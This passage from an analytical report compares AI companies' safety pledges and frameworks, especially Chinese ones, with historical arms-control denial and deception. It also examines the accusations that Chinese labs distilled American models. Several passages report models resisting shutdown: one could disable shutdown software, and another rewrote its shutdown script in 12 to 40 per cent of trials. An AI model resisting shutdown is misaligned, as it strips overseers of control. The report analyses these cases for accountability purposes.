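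The Technology Innovation Institute is harder to excuse, because its pledge was very nearly the Abu Dhabi government's own. The institute might argue that its Falcon models are too weak to pose severe risks. That may be true, but it could have kept its promise by publishing a short document making that argument. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with outside shareholders, did publish a framework, at a time when it needed US government permission to buy advanced chips. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that an outside party with something to withhold did more to get a framework written than closeness to a government did.

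A company can be on METR's list of frameworks even if it published late. xAI issued a draft at the deadline, promised a final version within three months and took about six. The list also can't show whether a company follows its framework.

### Seventeen Chinese signatures

Only one Chinese company signed the Seoul text in Seoul. Seven months later, in December 2024, seventeen signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text, as well as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the state-owned operator China Mobile, and a subsidiary of its state-owned rival China Telecom. DeepSeek also signed, though a common English translation gives its name as "DeepQuest".

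The alliance takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thought the ministry's backing gave the promises particular weight. An earlier pledge from the same alliance had prepared the way for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company that ignored this one might fail to comply with a later law. Singer found the text close to Seoul's, sometimes word for word, on adversarial testing, openness about a model's limits and internal safety teams. It went further on data security and mentioned open-source releases, but it left out the core of the Seoul text, the red lines that a company promises not to cross. Singer suggested that Beijing wanted to look welcoming to AI companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry.

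An employee could check most of the six commitments, such as whether the company has a named person responsible for safety and whether it attacks its own models before release ("red-teaming"). Outsiders depend on the transparency commitment, which lets a company tell the public about risks through model documentation, service agreements "or others", so a paragraph in the terms of service would be enough.

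In July 2025, CnAISDA launched its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) at the Shanghai conference, based on the alliance's text. The framework added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and rewrote the sixth, on frontier research. In the 2024 version of the sixth, companies had promised to assess "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents. The 2025 version addresses people misusing AI in high-risk settings and no longer mentions uncontrollable elements. This is surprising because CnAISDA's founding document had called for early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risk five months earlier. Perhaps the drafters thought misuse was more urgent, but the later text is weaker on loss of control.

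The companies also seek the trust of different audiences in the pledge's Chinese and English versions. The Chinese version calls self-discipline a key to winning 社会信任 (the trust of society), while in the English version the companies hope to gain "the trust of the international community". Both aims may be sincere.

The July text also started a dispute about DeepSeek. Some Western commentary treated it as a second round of signatures that DeepSeek had declined to join. Critics answered that the text was a plan for future work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek was among the firms that had just reported on a website of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) how they were carrying out the 2024 commitments. The text supports the critics on the main point. Members of CnAISDA launched it, and CAICT, the ministry's research institute that runs the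 alliance's secretariat, promised to work with the existing signatories through disclosure and testing. The text lists no companies, so DeepSeek's absence from it doesn't show that the company withdrew.

The company accounts are much weaker evidence of whether the signatories keep their promises, which is the more important question. Companies will seldom report their own failures to comply, and CAICT has reason to want its project to look successful. The accounts do make it harder for a company to say later that its pledge had lapsed.

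In November 2026, twenty organisations led by CAICT, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, made a new pledge at the Wuzhen internet conference, a "self-discipline convention" on AI agents (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). Its eight measures cover security defences and user protection, but also interoperability and faster deployment in industry, so a company could fulfil several of them by selling more agents.

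### Results that companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, tried to measure how much Chinese developers publicly disclose about the safety of particular models. The figures come from a summary of a Reuters report that China Economic Review published in 2026 as *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. The researchers reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They found a safety result they could match to the model for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and the result was available by launch for nine (about 1 per cent). They found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

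These numbers would look bad under any reasonable method, but they support less than the headline suggests. The count misses private testing, as the researchers acknowledged, and such testing certainly happens, because Chinese companies have to give regulators a safety assessment before they open a chatbot to the public. The count also weights every release equally. Suppose Norland's national laboratory releases one flagship and nineteen small variants, and publishes thorough tests of only the flagship. It would score 5 per cent, although readers would know a good deal about the only model likely to be dangerous. The period also starts in 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published safety results for each model. A fair comparison with American companies would require counting their releases the same way, including the small ones.

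The figure for results at launch matters most, particularly for open-weight models, because a company can patch or withdraw a chatbot if later tests go badly but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and most readers did not see its safety evaluation until that September, in the supplement to a *Nature* paper.

Western companies have also published safety information late. Google, which had signed the Seoul commitments, opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promises. Google had labelled the March version experimental, and a pledge about releases may mean little if the company decides which releases count.

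SemiAnalysis showed that Chinese companies disclose little, but none of the evidence so far shows that they disclose selectively, publishing good results and hiding bad ones. Showing that would require testing the undisclosed models and finding that they do worse than the disclosed ones. When DeepSeek published a description of how it trains its models, it said it had "always prioritised AI security" and warned users about hallucination and abuse, according to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. The warnings are useful to chatbot users, but general statements like these can't replace results on a particular model.

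### Passing a different test

Chinese regulators require detailed tests, mostly for risks other than catastrophic ones. The standards committee TC260 issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* in 2024, and it has since become a national standard. It requires each company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first risks listed involve content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to subvert state power or damage to the national image. The rest are discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers.

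The company must also prepare two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set includes questions on China's political system, culture and history. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first set and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second, so it can't pass by refusing every question about politics. The 2024 document also told companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it didn't require test questions on these dangers.

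Meeting the Chinese standard shows that a model mostly avoids what the state forbids. The requirement is partly censorship, but it isn't safety-washing, because the standard is public and Chinese companies know what it covers. A company can still mislead people by citing the result as proof of "safety" to readers who are thinking of runaway models or biological weapons. This is easy to do without lying because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

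In September 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University presented a version of DeepSeek's R1 with "Safe" in its name. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that "safe" meant the model would not produce "toxic and harmful speech, politically sensitive content, and incitement to illegal behavior". A foreign bank choosing a model would share two of those three concerns, but it would learn nothing from the label about whether the model could help a hacker. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a newer state-led effort to build a benchmark for data leaks and hallucinations. These are also real problems, but again they aren't the loss of control that Xi spoke of.

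The voluntary commitments make a similar substitution. The one on testing asks for "safety and reliability evaluations" of large models that focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as industry, medicine and law. These mostly test ability, so a company could report that its model does well on legal questions and count the result towards its safety pledge. This is the confusion between ability and safety that Ren and colleagues described.

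American officials have also mixed the two subjects. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it tested how easily attackers could take them over and counted how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. Its report kept the two measurements separate, but a politician could blur them by quoting only the conclusion that Chinese models are unsafe.

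### Frameworks that are hard to fail

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on METR's list against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so a good part of the shortfall isn't due to the difficulty of the subject.

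Much of the problem was vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate", and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Every framework scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, because the frameworks used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some companies measured their own risk against that of competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry.

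Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored what companies had written, not what they did, so a laboratory that tests carefully but writes badly would do poorly. They concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. That is a fair defence of the frameworks as working papers, but governments have begun to rely on them. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Such a law puts a financial penalty behind companies' pledges, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to remove any sentence that a court could find the company had broken.

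For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on their conduct as well as their documents, using 37 indicators. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud division a D-, and xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) an F. Z.ai and Alibaba also got a D- on frameworks, although neither had published one. In their comments, the reviewers attributed the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

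The index reflects the views of the institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The four companies that didn't answer, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the four lowest scores, so their low grades partly reflect unwillingness to talk to the institute. Still, the reviewers include Western academics and Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese scientists who worried about AI early, and the broad ranking resembles what Stelling and colleagues found on paper.

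The index's most serious finding is that by mid-2026 the companies at the top, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause on their own if a model approached their red lines. Some did so because competitors might not pause. Anthropic changed its pledge in the third version of its policy, in February 2026. METR keeps nine versions of that policy, going back to September 2023, so anyone can see what changed. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that without such a record, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

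Companies that weaken their safety pledges do not necessarily become less careful in practice. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, to gain time for safeguards, and that OpenAI disclosed it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. A two-month delay sets a company back against its competitors, so it is better evidence of concern than the abandoned promise was, although without that promise nobody can count on another delay.

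### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek had no published framework when the index came out in July. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had better controls than earlier ones but could still disable software meant to shut it down. On 3 December the company published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, which 程 (2026) described in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-sourced").

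DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These nearly match the four risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek probably wrote the policy partly for European regulators. For each risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier, meaning the leading models available only through a company's servers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns each risk its own level, so one dangerous ability is enough to trigger the stricter rules.

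- L1: the model is below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it online and release the weights.
- L2: the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier. Before releasing the weights, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, apply safeguards, test the model without its external filters, consider a staged release, and get approval from a new ethics committee.
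- L3: the model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the analysis leaves a margin of safety below the red lines, which it records internally.

The test without filters addresses a weakness of open weights. DeepSeek's website screens requests and answers, but downloaded copies of the model don't include this screening. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to examine one of its models, and Concordia found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without such guardrails and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

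Some of the clauses are much easier to check than others.

| What DeepSeek promises | What would breach it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A model card with every general-purpose release, including a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model, a summary of results and the reasons for release | Releasing a model without them | Anyone, on the day of release |
| Tests of open-weight models without external filters | Releasing weights without such tests | Outsiders in part, by running the weights and comparing results |
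| A level for each risk, by comparison with other models | Choosing a level that is too low | Outside testers, if DeepSeek names the models it used |
| Ethics committee approval at L2 and L3 | Releasing weights without approval | Staff, or a regulator who asks |
| Considering a staged release at L2 | Practically nothing | Nobody |
| A recorded safety margin at L3 | Releasing weights without the record | Staff, or a regulator who asks |
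| No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Hard to name, since DeepSeek decides what is acceptable | Nobody outside |

The model card requirement is the one most worth watching, because a missing card would be obvious at once. The L3 rule is stricter but nearly impossible to check from outside, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish its analysis of the margin. The committee has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). They come from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it sees a need. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. This is more structure than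 several of the Seoul signatories have described, but it is all internal to DeepSeek.

Another weakness of measuring risk by comparison is that a model's risk level can fall when a competitor releases the weights of a stronger one. Suppose that on some scale of hacking ability the strongest open-weight model scores 60, the frontier is at 80, and models become dangerous at 70. DeepSeek has a model at 72, so it falls under L2 and the company has to examine it against the red line. Then a competitor with no safety policy releases the weights of a model at 75. DeepSeek's unchanged model now falls under L1, and the company may release it under the ordinary procedure.

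DeepSeek could reply that once people can download the more dangerous model, releasing a weaker one adds little harm. This is often true of a single release but less true of many, since each new model reaches more users and has its own gaps in safeguards. The policy requires the company to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk, so its drafters had evidently considered the problem, but this record is also internal.

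### Promises to the White House

The closest American parallel to China's commitments is a set of eight pledges that companies made to the Biden White House from July 2023. They included testing models before release, securing model weights and reporting models' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored how well sixteen companies had kept the pledges, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half.

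The average score for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These low scores may mislead, because Wang and colleagues measured public evidence of compliance, and a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its most valuable files. Its actual compliance on security can differ widely from the public evidence. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases has the same limitation.

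The American average is based on companies' scores on a range of promises, while the Chinese 3.6 per cent is the share of individual models with published results, so the difference between them does not show that American companies are many times more honest. Both studies found that companies did best where a pledge asked for something they would have published anyway, such as a description of what a model can do, and worst where compliance was burdensome or hard to see.

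The US and Chinese governments have publicly done about equally little to enforce the companies' promises. The White House presented the American pledges as an achievement of the president, and companies said the pledges would remain in effect until regulation replaced them, but no agency was responsible for checking compliance. In China, CAICT said it would follow up, but it has made public only the companies' own accounts.

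### Intent or weak capacity

Showing that a company meant to mislead requires evidence that someone there knew the practice fell short and kept up the reassurance anyway. The best-known case of greenwashing provided unusually strong evidence of this. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, which could not have been written by accident. The equivalent in AI would be a company that gives testers a safer model than the one it sells. Something similar has happened with tests of ability. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a popular ranking, but the version that people could download was different. Meta had mentioned that the ranked model was experimental, so even that case falls short of plain deceit.

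A pattern in the test results a state leaves unpublished can also suggest safety-washing. Suppose Norland's laboratory tests twenty models, of which ten pass and ten fail, and publishes ten reports. If it left out the rest only because it lacked staff to write them up, about five of the ten reports should describe failures. If nine or ten describe passes, a staff shortage is a poor explanation. An analyst would need to learn how the unpublished models did from a leak, a regulator or later tests by others. Chinese regulators see assessments that the public does not, so they could make this comparison today if they wanted to.

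When inside evidence is missing, timing helps in judging a company's motives. A company that loosens a threshold well before any model reaches it may have learned something new, but loosening it a week before releasing a model that would have crossed it is much more suspicious. Similarly, a company that admits an embarrassing result before anyone else finds it is unlikely to be routinely hiding its other test results.

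Limited capacity excuses some failures better than others. Measuring whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes rare specialists, and small companies may not know how. Writing a framework that states which risks a company looks for and who can stop a release takes a few weeks. Mistral, Z.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute could all have done that, so they went so long without one for some reason other than lack of skill, possibly lack of interest.

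DeepSeek's record is more consistent with a late-developing capacity for safety work than with deceit. It signed the 2024 commitments but for a long time published little about the safety of its models. It then paid for an outside evaluation, which was unflattering, and eight days after Concordia AI published it, DeepSeek adopted a policy with at least one clause that anyone can check. Pressure from regulators in Beijing or Brussels may have influenced this more than conviction did, as may be true of any company's framework. Liu Xiaojie, a reporter at the Shanghai business daily Yicai, doubted whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's next open-weight release will provide early evidence. If its model card omits the results without filters, the late-capacity explanation will be considerably weaker.

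## Denial, concealment and false declarations

Outsiders can compare a safety pledge with a laboratory's practice only if they can see some of that practice. If a government hides all of it, they can judge it only by its statements. Two arms-control cases, one Soviet and one Iraqi, show how far such statements can be trusted, because the truth later came out in both.

### Secrecy, denial and deception

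Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, define denial as trying to block information that an opponent could use to learn some truth, and deception as trying to make an opponent believe something untrue. Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, argued in *Toward a General Theory of Deception* (1982) that every deception hides something real and shows something false in its place, even if that is only an empty field.

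Secrecy alone does not mislead. Suppose Norland announces that its military AI laboratory will publish nothing. Foreigners learn little about the laboratory, but they know that information is being withheld. If Norland also builds a laboratory under a hospital, that is denial, because foreigners don't know it exists. If it then shows visitors a harmless model from the first laboratory and falsely calls it the best in the country, that is deception.

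Silence can mislead when people have come to expect a report. If Norland has reported every serious accident with its models for five years and then keeps quiet about one, readers will assume that nothing happened.

Deception is difficult to carry out. According to Godson and Wirtz, a successful campaign needs a plan that many ministries follow, knowledge of what the target is ready to believe, ways to reach the target, and some means of learning whether the deception has worked. This is a reason to doubt claims that a government's contradictory statements are a deliberate plot. Poor coordination between its offices is often a more likely explanation.

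### Hiding good practice

A government may hide bad practice because it fears sanctions, lost customers, embarrassment or pressure to stop. Godson and Wirtz add that a state is most exposed when rivals detect a weapons programme before the weapons are ready, as Iraq was in 1981, when Israel bombed its Osirak nuclear complex. A government that expected an attack or an embargo once its AI passed some threshold would have the same reason to hide how close it was.

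A careful government may have nearly as much to hide as a careless one. A thorough safety report lists what a model can do and where its safeguards failed, which an attacker would also want to know. If an army learns through careful testing that its drones mistake tractors for tanks in snow and publishes the result, the enemy will wait for snow to attack. Publishing even a good plan for containing a model that copies itself could reveal to rivals that the laboratory has such a model or expects one soon. This trade-off between transparency and security affects every inspection scheme, and it means that a government's silence about its tests is only weak evidence that the tests are poor.

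### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union signed it at once and joined the United States and Britain as one of the three governments that keep its official copies. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

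Within about two years, the Soviet leadership had begun to expand its biological weapons work. It created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian enterprise making vaccines and medicines, and placed much of the secret research there. The disguise worked partly because Biopreparat did make medicines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States and presented the meat story with clinical details. Some American scientists found it credible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969. They had some reason to, since anthrax occurs naturally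 in the region and people can catch it from infected meat.

To build confidence, members of the convention also agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union used its declarations to present its work, falsely, as peaceful or defensive.

People inside the programme did the most to expose it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush raised his account privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because neither wanted to weaken the Soviet leader or upset other arms talks. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991 and, despite obstruction, saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research.

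In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In its declaration that year, Russia admitted to offensive work from 1946 to March 1992. Meselson went to Sverdlovsk with a team that mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples that the KGB missed. The admission was still incomplete. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and its officials have since taken back parts of what Yeltsin said.

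Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that they weren't. Nixon's renunciation was true, but for more than twenty years it failed to convince Soviet officials, its most important audience.

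### Iraq's declaration

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles and to destroy them under supervision. Iraq declared some and hid others. That summer it destroyed many of the hidden ones without inspectors present and without keeping full records. It denied ever having made biological weapons until 1995, when inspectors' findings and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law forced it to admit that it had. In 2000, Godson and Wirtz wrote that no one seemed to believe Iraq was complying.

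In November 2002 the UN Security Council demanded a new and complete declaration from Iraq. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December and maintained that it had no banned weapons. Much of the declaration was old material, and the American government called its omissions a breach. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had declared making 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroying it all in 1991, but had given no convincing evidence of the destruction. American and allied forces invaded in March.

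The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country and found no stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, although Saddam had hoped to rebuild the programme once sanctions ended. The declaration's central claim was true, though not every detail was accurate. Some Iraqi missiles flew beyond the permitted 150 kilometres, and over the following years American soldiers found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, mostly corroded.

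Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons, partly because it had done so without witnesses. Iraqi scientists later told the Iraq Survey Group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened of him to admit it. Saddam also had a reason to leave doubt about whether Iraq still had weapons. He told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in 2004, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he refused inspectors. He therefore spent several years obstructing inspections that would have cleared him.

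### Two errors, and what changes with AI

Many outsiders believed a false Soviet denial, and most governments disbelieved a largely true Iraqi one. Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely. American intelligence analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and were determined not to do so again. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that they had come to treat missing evidence as a sign of Iraqi concealment. By that reasoning, even the most thorough search could not have cleared Iraq.

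Listeners also tend to believe what suits their plans. In the 1920s Germany hid its rearmament from Allied inspectors, partly behind "Advertising Squadrons" that offered skywriting but were the first units of a new air force. Godson and Wirtz recount that the British inspector Commander Fanshawe later told his German counterpart, "Not one word you uttered was true," and thanked him for lying so cleverly that the inspectors could believe it. The lie suited the Allies, who had little appetite for enforcing the treaty. In 2002 the American government was eager to act against Iraq, and it used doubts about Iraq's records as an argument for war.

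Analysts start with less evidence on AI than they had in either case. No treaty obliges governments to declare their AI systems, so a government that hides one has usually filed no false declaration that others could hold against it. The Sverdlovsk leak killed people along a line that led back to the plant, but a model that tries to escape its test environment may leave only a log file, which a few employees can delete. Open weights let anyone examine the model itself, an advantage Cold War analysts never had, but military systems will hardly ever be released that way.

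The truth about an AI model is also less clear-cut. Soviet leaders knew whether they had anthrax, but even the people who build an AI model don't fully understand it. The Soviet Union kept its secret for almost twenty years, and an AI model would be obsolete long before then. The truth about a dangerous model could therefore come out after it no longer mattered, or after the model had done damage.

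Iraq's experience suggests that an honest laboratory that deletes a dangerous model should keep the test records and have an outsider watch the deletion. Otherwise, it may be unable to convince anyone later that the model is gone.

### Accusations of copying

In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute concerns outsiders who do it secretly and against a company's terms of use. This matters for safety because a copy may reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards, and because a company that copied in secret has also misled people about how it built its model.

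Suspicion goes back at least to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extract large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

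The American government repeated the accusation in April, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reported. Axios also recalled the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets, which was theft in the ordinary sense. A jury heard the evidence in that case and convicted him in January 2026, but no jury has yet tested the distillation claims.

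In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported researchers' objections that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked about a world record, pointing out that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 1 July and Moonshot had released K3 on 15 July. Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model from scratch. But developers refine a model on new examples in the final weeks before release, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers then. Xian's joke also didn't address earlier versions of Claude.

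The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three American security agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), concealing their activity through resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

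The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills that the companies allegedly copied but include no account records or samples that an outsider could check. The dates in DeepSeek's entry are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it copied from a list of models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list existed. It updated both models later that year, and the agencies may have meant the updates. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after the stated period. This looks like careless drafting and doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it gives readers reason to be cautious about details they can't check.

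Anthropic has published more numbers than the agencies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reported the figures in its September account of campaigns against Claude. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages in the last column are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
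| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic can see who seems to be behind an account, but not what a company does with Claude's answers. The agencies wrote that MiniMax also used Claude to write its own software. That may break the terms of use, but it isn't distillation, and a company with thousands of programmers could generate millions of exchanges that way.

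The totals also depend on which accounts Anthropic assigns to which company. Earlier in the year, it told the US Senate in a letter that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came after the period the letter covered. Either Alibaba's use grew sharply or Anthropic later linked many more accounts to it.

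The accusers have interests of their own. Fudan University noted that Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China, a policy the company already supported. On the day of the agencies' advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Officials can use distillation to explain China's progress without admitting that its engineers are good.

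Several American companies with separate records have reported similar distillation by Chinese developers. On 30 September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's charge against Moonshot. A month later, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's newest model after Anthropic tightened its defences. Chinese developers probably did distil American models on a large scale, but there is much weaker public evidence that they depend on distillation or that Beijing knew about it.

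### What Beijing denied

Chinese officials responded mostly in general terms. In July they said that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Days later the commerce ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). After the September advisory, the foreign ministry credited China's success to "high-level technological self-reliance" and told Washington to stop its smears.

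The commerce ministry went further the same day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless, but did not claim that Chinese companies never distil American models. It also described distillation as a neutral and common practice that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Xinhua's report does not name the American companies that had supposedly "disclosed" distilling Chinese models, so the counter-accusation is harder to check than the accusation.

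Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the foreign ministry had not addressed any of the allegations against particular companies, and that no company was known to have addressed them either. This is only mildly suspicious, because a foreign ministry spokesperson probably doesn't know what is in Moonshot's training data, and an innocent company might have to reveal its methods to clear itself. If the spokesperson didn't know, her denial wasn't a lie, but it also isn't evidence about whether the allegations are true.

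DeepSeek had made a more specific denial a year earlier. It told the referees of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used in training contained some AI-written answers. This denial deserves more weight than the ministry's, because OpenAI could in principle check it against its own records.

The American agencies recommended some deception themselves, advising American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copied data would be less useful. A customer who received such an answer would believe something false about what the model could do, which fits Godson and Wirtz's definition of deception. The aim is defensive, but a company can mistake an honest customer for a distiller. The government's advice also gives foreign users reason to wonder whether American models are answering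 them properly.

### Why guilty and innocent both deny

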